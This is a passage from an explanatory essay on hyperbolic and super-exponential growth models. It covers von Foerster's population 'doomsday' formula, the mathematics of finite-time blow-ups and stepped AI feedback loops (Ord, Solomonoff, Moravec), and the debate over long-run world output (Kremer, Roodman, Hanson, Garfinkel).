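His results conflict with the claim that the formula held for two thousand years. His curve reaches 390 million people in 1191, whereas the 1960 formula gives only 230 million. For 10,000 BCE, the newer estimates put the population at 4.5 million, but the formula gives 16 million. The story about Elizabeth I also looks doubtful. A curve fitted to population growth up to 1700 blows up in 3130, about eleven centuries after the date she could supposedly have found.

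The economist Javier Birchenall reaches a similar judgement in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, an October 2026 commentary in *Science*. Slashdot quotes his warning against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". If the steep hyperbola began only around 1700, less than three centuries of the 1960 paper's two thousand years of data showed the growth that the paper projected forward.

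Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. The timing fits his explanation, but industrialization tends to raise both quantities, so the match can't show how much of the population growth came from fuel and how much from medicine or farming.

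In place of the blow-up, he forecasts a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The population that DeGeurin reports for 2026 is already above 8.23 billion. The forecast uses World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and three more years of growth at around 70 million a year would take them past 8.23 billion too.

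The problem is probably his choice of curve. It is almost symmetrical about 2030, so the population falls afterwards as steeply as it rose before, which nothing about births and deaths requires. His formula also puts the highest growth rate in about 1998, at roughly 1.6% a year, but the actual rate peaked three decades earlier at over 2%. Like the 1960 formula, his fits the size of the population closely but its growth rate poorly. Yakovenko allows that the population peak could come a decade or two later than 2030.

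He expects growth to slow because he thinks its time scale cannot become much shorter than a human life. This is similar to the demographers' point about pregnancy, but with a longer and more realistic limit. It could explain why the growth rate stopped rising, but the decline in births is still needed to explain why the rate has fallen since the 1960s.

### How literally to take the forecast

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction, and contrasted his "earnest and scholarly equations" with the revelations of a mystic. He did little to correct that impression. He defended his paper in spirited replies to critical letters, and never wrote about population again after the debate.

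Von Foerster's papers suggest that he knew how the forecast would look. MacEachern reports that an early version had humanity "choke" to death on the forecast day. In the printed version, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", which is clearer and funnier. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern sees the same stagecraft in the article. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doesn't think von Foerster and his co-authors believed humanity would end on that day.

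MacEachern reads the article as an exercise in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Von Foerster was a leading figure in that field. On this reading, humans organize themselves so well that famine and disease no longer hold their numbers down, and they therefore have to limit their numbers deliberately by lowering the birth rate.

Luis Rocha, whose early career von Foerster supported, discussed the paper with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha describes the paper as tongue-in-cheek, meant to show that a model with unchanging rules is hopeless and that people should act before the planet's limits force a change. He suggests that its larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that adapt.

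The call to action is plainly in the paper, but the lesson about extrapolation is much harder to find. Von Foerster and colleagues themselves extrapolate from the past when they point out that their formula held through several technological revolutions and infer "with considerable confidence" that technology will go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. Rocha may be reporting what von Foerster later came to think about the paper.

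Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot evidently took the fit seriously, since they screened the estimates and reported margins of error. They used the infinite population to show that the trend could not last. The paper's subtitle makes the date depend on population growing as it had for the previous two thousand years, and in the final section they argue for making sure that it doesn't.

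## Growth faster than exponential that never becomes infinite

The growth equation makes a quantity's growth rate vary as a power of its size, so the quantity has a blow-up date whenever that rate rises with size. If the rate instead rises more slowly than any power, the quantity can outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date.

Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, with its growth rate continuing to rise by ten percentage points a month. The measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting size after one year and three trillion times after two, but it is finite at every t.

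A forecaster who assumed hyperbolic growth would still calculate a blow-up date from these figures. On a hyperbola, the time left before the blow-up equals the growth rate divided by how fast that rate is rising. In month 3 the rate is 30% and rising by 10 points a month, so the forecaster would predict a blow-up three months later, in month 6. The same calculation gives month 12 when made in month 6, when the rate is 60%, and month 24 when made in month 12.

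### The blow-up condition

The growth equation is one case of a more general rule,

dY/dt = f(Y)

where f(Y) can be any formula that gives the speed of growth from the present size. At that speed, a small gain dY takes a time of dY/f(Y). Adding up these times for every gain between today's level, Y₀, and infinity gives

time to blow-up = ∫ dY/f(Y), from Y₀ to infinity

Y becomes infinite in finite time if and only if this integral is finite and f(Y) stays above zero. If f(Y) reached zero, Y would stop growing. Super-exponential growth requires only that the growth rate, f(Y)/Y, eventually rise past every fixed level. Kendiukhov applied the same integral to self-improving AI in 2020.

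The table compares four formulas. Y starts at 2 in each case, logarithms are base 2, and a constant multiplying each formula makes the first doubling take one year.

| f(Y) | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings | First thousand doublings | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | never |
| Y log Y | 0.58 years | 0.42 years | 3.5 years | 10.0 years | never |
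| Y(log Y)² | 0.33 years | 0.17 years | 1.82 years | 1.998 years | after 2 years |
| Y² | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 1.998 years | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

In the second row, the nth doubling takes at least 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows very slowly, but it eventually exceeds any given number, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. In the third row, the nth doubling takes 2/(n(n + 1)) years, and these times add up to two years.

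The curve in the second row is a double exponential. An exponential is multiplied by the same factor every year, but the value of this curve is squared every year. It starts at 2, rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over the next four years, and has more than 300 digits after ten. The forecaster who assumed a hyperbola would always put the blow-up about 17 months away.

The curve in the third row has a blow-up date but is not a hyperbola, because its growth rate rises as a power of log Y rather than of Y. Ord uses "singular growth" for any curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

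### Kurzweil's case for the double exponential

The roboticist Hans Moravec found this borderline in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where he assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate that depends on their speed. Knowledge grew exponentially if speed was proportional to knowledge, and became infinite at a finite date if speed was proportional to the square of knowledge. He could not solve the cases in between.

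Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that Y does not blow up, or become infinite in finite time, if its relative growth rate rises with the logarithm of Y instead of a power of Y. If dY/dt = Y(1 + log Y), Y grows as a double exponential, but squaring the logarithmic factor makes Y blow up. Multiplying Y(1 + log Y) by a further factor, essentially the logarithm of the logarithm of Y, gives a triple exponential, and Y still does not blow up unless that last factor is raised to a power above 1. The pattern continues with any number of nested logarithms, so there is no slowest formula that blows up.

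In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that year, Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. He thought it hard to justify on theoretical grounds that knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. He argued, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that the value of a network with n users grows as n log n, because its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of their number. Ord independently reached the same formula for the case where each AI researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

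Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This is a poor reason to prefer the double exponential, which also passes every finite limit. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the universe can support about 10^90 calculations per second. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year exceeds that number in less than nine years. Physical limits would stop growth along either curve, and they don't show which curve growth follows before it gets near those limits.

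Sandberg criticizes a similar argument by two economists, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen. They required that knowledge in a growth model stay finite at every future date and have no starting date in the past. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of its current level, only exponential growth, where the power is one, meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model need not hold forever to be accurate for a while.

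Sandberg also questions how Kurzweil derived a double exponential. In Kurzweil's earlier model, knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the available computing resources, which grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg argues that the singularity would return if knowledge also increased the resources. That is true if resources rise as any power of knowledge, but if they rise only with its logarithm, the result is another double exponential.

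Ord thinks the zone between exponential growth and a blow-up is narrow in continuous models. Duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of it. He thinks the zone is much wider in models that include the time feedback takes.

### Feedback that comes in steps

A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Most ways for AI to improve AI involve a delay, because developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its speaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps.

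If Yₙ is the level after n turns of the loop, the next level is

Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ + f(Yₙ)

With f(Y) = Y² and a starting value of 1, the solution to the differential equation becomes infinite after exactly one unit of time. By then the stepped version has taken one step and reached 2. Its next values are 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, on the sixth step, almost 11 trillion. Each value is slightly more than the square of the one before, so growth is roughly doubly exponential.

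Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations and epidemics. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many turns fit in before any given date. A more powerful formula makes the gain from each turn larger but still finite, so it can't produce a singularity.

Generation time, the time one pass through a loop takes, is different from doubling time. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but half the generation time. If every pass takes the same time but brings a larger proportional gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without capability becoming infinite in finite time.

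Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found a similar contrast between continuous and stepwise models in which new things arise by combining old ones. The continuous models reproduce the hyperbolic growth of world population and output and become infinite at a finite date, while the stepwise versions stay finite at every date. The researchers conclude that the apparent singularities come from treating time as continuous.

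Growth that happens in steps can still blow up. In the main model of *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, improvements arrive one at a time, but whenever the returns ratio is above 1, the waits between them shrink so quickly that infinitely many arrive in a finite time. The stepwise models of Bellina and colleagues stay finite because every step lasts equally long. That assumption is odd for population, because births come more often as the number of people grows.

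### Generation times that shrink

Ord therefore lets the generation time vary. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn of the loop. His singularity theorem says that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
2. The gains from successive turns add up to more than any finite number.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time. If it fails, only finitely many turns fit in before any date. If the second condition fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many turns. If both hold, capability passes every finite level within a finite time. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, but if those times shrink quickly enough, even adding 1 on each turn is enough.

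The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had the idea behind the simplest example. In Ord's version of it, AI systems do all the research that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling makes these researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The total approaches

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a continuous model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with today's human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machines. His two equations are

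dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger research community makes the cost of computing fall faster. The constant A is set so that humans alone would double x every four years. Once the machines match the human community, the doubling time falls to two years.

For any positive R, the solution to the equations becomes infinite in a finite time. When R is 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and Solomonoff calculated that the solution becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, the time was 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, it was 21.51 years. (Solving his equations exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting spending by a factor of 100 makes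 the wait less than five times as long because computing keeps getting cheaper.

Solomonoff did not expect the community to become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. Their fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within 11 years of the starting point.

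Moravec showed that speed need not double with every generation. He had first assumed that each piece of knowledge multiplied computer speed, but decided this was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If the first generation of machines takes two years and the nth is only n times as fast as the first, ten generations take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29, and speed never becomes infinite in finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. The borderline between these cases runs through n log n, n log n log log n and so on, as it did for f(Y).

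### A fixed delay

A theorem in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives the same result without dividing progress into steps. It assumes that a deployment delay, D, separates an improvement from its effect on research. In the notation used here, growth follows

dY/dt = cY(t)^(1−β) × Y(t − D)^λ

The research workforce depends on the systems that existed a time D earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level. If there is no delay, the model reduces to the growth equation with b = λ − β. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time, whatever the returns ratio.

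During the first stretch of length D, the AI workforce depends only on past capability, so it is finite and already known. Because ideas get harder to find, current capability can't become infinite by itself in that time. It is therefore still finite when the stretch ends, and the same reasoning applies to every later stretch.

If the returns ratio r is above 1, growth is still doubly exponential. In the long run, log Y grows by a factor of r in every period of length D, the delay. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, log Y doubles about every 6.4 months.

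The theorem does not cover systems that also have immediate feedback. AI systems might use better research tools at once, while improvements to the underlying model waited for the next training run. If the immediate feedback were strong enough to meet the blow-up condition on its own, the system would again have a singularity. In practice, even new tools take time to build and use.

### When generation time reaches a floor

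Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a floor, he considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at the current rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research, and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
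4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the exponential turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve.

The third phase is exponential only if every turn of the loop improves capability by the same proportion. If each turn adds the same fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If the proportional gain per turn keeps increasing without limit, growth stays super-exponential even at the floor.

How much a floor slows growth depends on where it is set. The table uses the earlier case in which capability doubles on every turn and the first turn takes two years. Each turn takes half as long as the last until the turn length reaches the floor. Without a floor, capability would become infinite after four years.

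| Shortest possible generation | Capability after 4 years | Capability after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 32 times the start | 512 times |
| One month | 64 times | about 260,000 times |
| One week | 256 times | about 10^18 times |
| One day | 2,048 times | about 10^113 times |

The length of a generation almost certainly has a floor above zero, because signals can't travel faster than light and every computation takes some time. But that floor could be a fraction of a second, so this argument rules out infinite growth and very little else. Claiming a floor of months requires evidence about particular feedback loops.

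Ord notes that these loops range in length from seconds to decades. Replacing the current method of printing the most advanced chips could take decades, while finding a better way to pretrain a model (its initial training on large amounts of data) takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, in seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. This is reasonable, but it doesn't put a number on the minimum loop length. An AI that could learn major new skills without a new training run would replace a loop of months with a much shorter one.

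### How much the missing infinity matters

Whether a curve has a blow-up date can be a very bad guide to how fast it grows. Ord uses two loops to show how sharp his theorem is. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years, and each generation multiplies Y by 2^Y. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to Y. Only the second has a singularity, because only its generation times have a finite sum.

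The first loop never becomes infinite, but it grows far faster than the second on any timescale that people care about. Suppose both start with Y = 1. The first passes through 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it reaches a number with 620 digits. The second reaches only about 70 after fifty years and a little over 500 after a hundred, then becomes infinite about seven months later.

The delay theorem has the same limitation. With a delay of one day and r = 1.386, Y does not blow up, but in the long run log Y doubles about every two days. People living through such growth would not notice that it stayed finite. Kurzweil's singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite either.

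Growth can be dangerous without being super-exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped, each year would bring as much progress as a decade used to. Society would have much less time to respond, although the curve would have the same shape as before.

A double exponential also has rising growth rates but no blow-up date t*, so a forecaster who infers such a date from rising growth rates has assumed it by choosing a hyperbola. Measurements can't settle the choice with certainty, because whether a blow-up occurs depends on how f(Y) behaves as Y goes to infinity. Two formulas for f(Y) can agree at every level of Y that anyone has observed, even if one produces a blow-up and the other doesn't.

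Generation times are easier to observe. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

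## Long-run world output: one accelerating curve or several exponentials

World output grows far faster today than it did in ancient times. Some researchers see a single accelerating curve that goes back at least 12,000 years. Others see long periods of growth at a roughly steady rate, with sharp increases in that rate when people took up farming and again during the Industrial Revolution. A single hyperbola would reach infinity at a finite date, but if the record consists of separate periods, today's growth rate could last as long as its causes do.

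### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation of the single curve comes from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) and combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people can produce more food, their numbers rise until income per person is back at subsistence level. The second is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention costs the same however many people use it. A population twice as large therefore produces twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

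Let N be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, Kremer sets total output at A × N^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then A/N^(1−α). Population grows until this equals the subsistence income, m:

N^(1−α) = A/m

If 1 − α is a third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate gN, where g is the research productivity of one person, so

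(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

This is the growth equation with b = 1. Growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, b falls to α, about two-thirds, which is still positive.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that go back to 1 million BCE. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The best-fitting b for the whole series was 1.03, and other choices of period and weighting gave values from 0.91 to 1.43.

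In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) separately tested the Malthusian assumption by comparing countries. They found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not to significantly higher incomes.

Kremer did not expect the curve to continue. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes slowly rise, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children. The slowdown in population growth since the 1960s therefore limits where the theory applies but does not refute it.

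### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's most original evidence comes from comparing isolated regions, so it does not depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. For more than 11,000 years, almost no inventions could pass between them. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced the furthest by 1500.

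| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 24. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is far smaller than Tasmania, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Adding the island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

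The ranking is fair evidence that larger populations invent more, but larger landmasses also have more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order. The test also provides little evidence about the value of b. When Kremer set research productivity high enough to match the Old World's population density, the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate. That productivity was also about six times as high as the growth record implies.

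### A shared date in 2052

If population and output drive each other's growth, they should share a blow-up date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for a shared date in world population, world output and six stock-market indices, and estimated it at 2052 ± 10 years.

Their simplest fits put the date later than that range, at 2078 for world population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index. Johansen and Sornette considered these dates unreliable because curves with quite different dates fit the data almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added waves that get shorter as the blow-up approaches. The waves follow some of the ups and downs in the data, but adding adjustable constants improves almost any fit.

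Johansen and Sornette also fitted a hyperbola to the population figures themselves, but to the logarithms of the figures for output and share prices. Fitting the logarithms gives a curve like the one for Y(log Y)², which has a blow-up date but no fixed b. The fits therefore agree on a date but not on a single law of growth.

They took the singularity as a sign that growth was about to change in character. Population growth had already peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their date, so they thought the transition might have begun. But faster growth would support the curve and slower growth would support the transition, so hardly any outcome could count against this reading.

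### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman calculates world output by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person, which he sets at $400 a year (in 1990 dollars) in 10,000 BCE. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, he mostly uses figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per person therefore drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

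For ancient times, this series adds little information to the population figures. Kremer and Roodman take most of those figures from the same historical atlas, so their two curves are not independent evidence about the ancient world.

The advance is in the statistics. Roodman adds two terms to the growth equation:

growth rate = cY^b + δ + random shock

Here δ is a steady gain or loss, such as the loss of old knowledge. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Because growth depends on size, an early shock affects all later growth. In one of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

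Fitted to the actual series, the model gives b = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated futures blow up by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way for that median date. The chance of no blow-up is about 1 in 10^69, calculated on the assumption that the equation is right. The possibility that it is wrong is a much larger source of uncertainty. Roodman also tried other versions of the data.

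| Data | b | Median blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures raised by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

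Changing the ancient figures by a large factor barely changes the date. Recent figures matter much more. Adding data for 2000 to 2019 made the median date 16 years later.

Roodman also checked how surprising each observation was, given the model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All the figures since 1990 have been low. If the model were right, high and low results would come in no particular order. Their clustering suggests that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has fallen short of it.

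The shortfall is clearer in the growth rate. A hyperbola with b = 0.55 that blows up in 2047 passes close to actual output in 2019, but its growth rate that year is 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, while actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7%. Similarly, the 1960 population formula was close to the actual population in 1993 but had too high a growth rate. By 2026, Roodman's curve reaches about $130 trillion, while growth of around 3% a year has brought actual output to only about $90 trillion.

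The model does much worse with income per person, which was nearly flat for millennia and then rose steeply. When Roodman fitted it to that series, the median simulated path became infinite by 6600 BCE. He considers the model less suitable for this series because it allows a quantity to grow only by being reinvested.

### Hanson's three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the main alternative. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two million years of world output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. Hanson later put their doubling times at roughly 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years. Output is a weighted combination of all three, so a new mode can begin as a tiny part of the economy and take over because it grows faster. The fit suggests that farming replaced hunting but industry worked alongside farming, which would have made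 the Industrial Revolution the smoother of the two transitions.

In Hanson's fit, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern continued, a new mode could appear within a century. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the estimate that output would then double in "roughly two weeks or less". Hanson also considered a much slower mode that doubled output every two years. Even if it lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end after forty years.

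A sequence of exponentials can therefore reach infinite output in finite time, as a hyperbola does. Suppose that each mode multiplies output by 300 and the next grows a hundred times as fast. Over many modes, the growth rate then rises with output as it does in the growth equation with b of about 0.8. If output doubles every 15 years in the industrial mode, eight doublings take 120 years. The next eight take 1.2 years, and the eight after that take about four days. The total time is finite even for infinitely many modes, as Roodman also points out.

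This forecast rests on only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. With so few cases, the apparent regularity could easily be a coincidence. Hanson himself says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

Nielsen rejects dividing growth into separate periods. He plots 1/Y against time, as Yakovenko does for population, and argues that a straight line cannot be divided into stages. But on such a graph, two centuries of industrial growth are squeezed against the bottom axis, where large differences in output are hard to see. With Nielsen's published constants, the curve for world output also reaches infinity in 1979. He says that growth began to leave the curve around 1950 but is still close to it, which cannot be true of output after 1979 because the curve ends there.

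### How good are the old numbers?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the single curve in data from before the modern era. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The figures appear in an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admit, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

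A historical database that climate researchers use gives the uncertainty in world population as 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published series rarely differ by more than 30%, but they have drawn on one another for decades. Kremer got similar results from three other series, but this borrowing makes the agreement less reassuring.

Errors of this size can erase the evidence for acceleration during the farming era. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel's post, identified the population estimate for the year 1 as a weak point in the data. The table shows what happens if Kremer's figure for that year is too low by a factor of 1.5 and his figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500 are correct.

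| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 | Doubling time from the year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

With the higher figure, growth slowed down instead of speeding up.

Kremer addressed part of this problem. If a population estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date onwards looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly and hide the acceleration he was looking for. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones believed in sudden jumps followed by plateaus, so their guesses were unlikely to favour a smooth curve. These are good reasons to think that he did not find acceleration merely because the data were noisy, but the information about the ancient world is still missing.

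Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, including population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. The best-founded datasets were at least weakly at odds with steady acceleration. Several regions seem to have had a burst of growth around when intensive farming began. Christiano doubts that such finds can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, and Garfinkel acknowledges that they may be uninformative.

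Growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend does. Roodman's statistical tests do not show which explanation is right, because they mostly compare a hyperbola with a single exponential for all of history, a model almost nobody defends.

### Above zero or equal to one

Garfinkel defined the hypothesis he was testing as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means b = 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether b is greater than 0, since any positive value produces a blow-up. From 10,000 BCE to 1500, population rose roughly a hundredfold, so the growth rate should also have risen a hundredfold if b is 1, but only about thirteenfold if b is 0.55, Roodman's estimate. Evidence that growth accelerated less than Kremer claimed may therefore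 be compatible with Roodman's estimate.

Garfinkel had also estimated b from the population data up to 1700. The plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but includes zero. Taken at face value, the figures are consistent with either exponential growth or a mild hyperbola, but Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are poor.

Because the data don't settle the question, much of the argument is about which explanation to prefer before looking at them. Christiano thinks the single curve should be preferred by default, because three exponentials need more adjustable constants and so should fit better even if they are wrong. He adds that they fit the data after 1500 badly. In Kremer's table, population growth rises from 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.58% in the early nineteenth and 2% in the 1960s, with interruptions, instead of jumping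 once from a low rate to a high one.

Garfinkel answered that a transition could take several centuries and spread unevenly across the world, which would also produce a gradual rise. Maize and potatoes from the Americas fed much of the population growth after Columbus's voyages, which makes that growth harder to interpret. Garfinkel also doubts that one equation with fixed constants could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers, because their economies grew for different reasons.

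Both positions have a weakness. A gradual transition fits the data partly because it can take almost any shape, and so predicts little. But an equation's simplicity is no reason to believe it when the process it describes has changed, and Yakovenko's newer population fits needed different constants before and after 1700. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, a 1999 paper by the economist Charles Jones, combines the two views. In its model, more people produce more ideas, which allow the population to grow further, but the take-off also depends heavily on institutions that reward inventors better than before.

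### Steady growth at the frontier

The richest countries have the best data, which show hardly any acceleration in growth. Income per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries near the technological frontier, as the United States has long been, can't grow for long by copying others, so their record is the best guide to how fast new technology raises incomes. World output can grow faster for a time while poorer countries such as China catch up.

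At 1.7% a year, income per person rises nearly thirtyfold in two centuries. If its growth rate had followed the growth equation with b = 0.55, the rate would have risen more than sixfold, to over 10% a year.

In the early 1990s, Jones offered an explanation, which Kremer discusses. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of technology settles at a level proportional to population growth. Steady population growth then produces steady technical progress. But Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. A rising share of people working in research probably offset the slowdown, but that share can't rise forever.

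Roodman thinks steady growth is the real puzzle. In the standard models, the growth rate is constant because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever happens to the economy. He shows that without that assumption, growth can accelerate. In his example, one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice the resources are used twice as well. With four times as much to invest, the next round triples all four inputs, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

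This shows that growth can accelerate without exotic assumptions, but not that it is accelerating. Two centuries of steady growth could be a pause in a much longer trend, as Roodman suggests, or the end of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the ancient data.

### Is productivity growth even exponential?

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, may be growing more slowly than an exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, which corresponds to b = −1 in the growth equation.

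*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern of constant increments across countries and periods. Its statistical comparison favours this additive pattern over exponential growth even if one initially thinks it unlikely. Professional forecasts of productivity also follow the additive pattern more closely than the exponential one.

Incomes can still rise by larger amounts each year, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. Over longer periods, Philippon finds that the yearly gain in productivity increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential, or like a hyperbola if the steeper lines come quickly enough.

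The blog The Roots of Progress objects that this leaves open the most interesting question, which is how often such breaks occur and how large they are. Philippon suggests that they happen at random, with a chance of 0.5% to 1% a year, or once every one to two centuries on average. If that chance never changed and every break made the line steeper by a similar factor, growth would be exponential in the long run. For growth to be faster than exponential, the breaks would have to come closer together or get larger, and three breaks are too few to show either.

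### What changed around 1960

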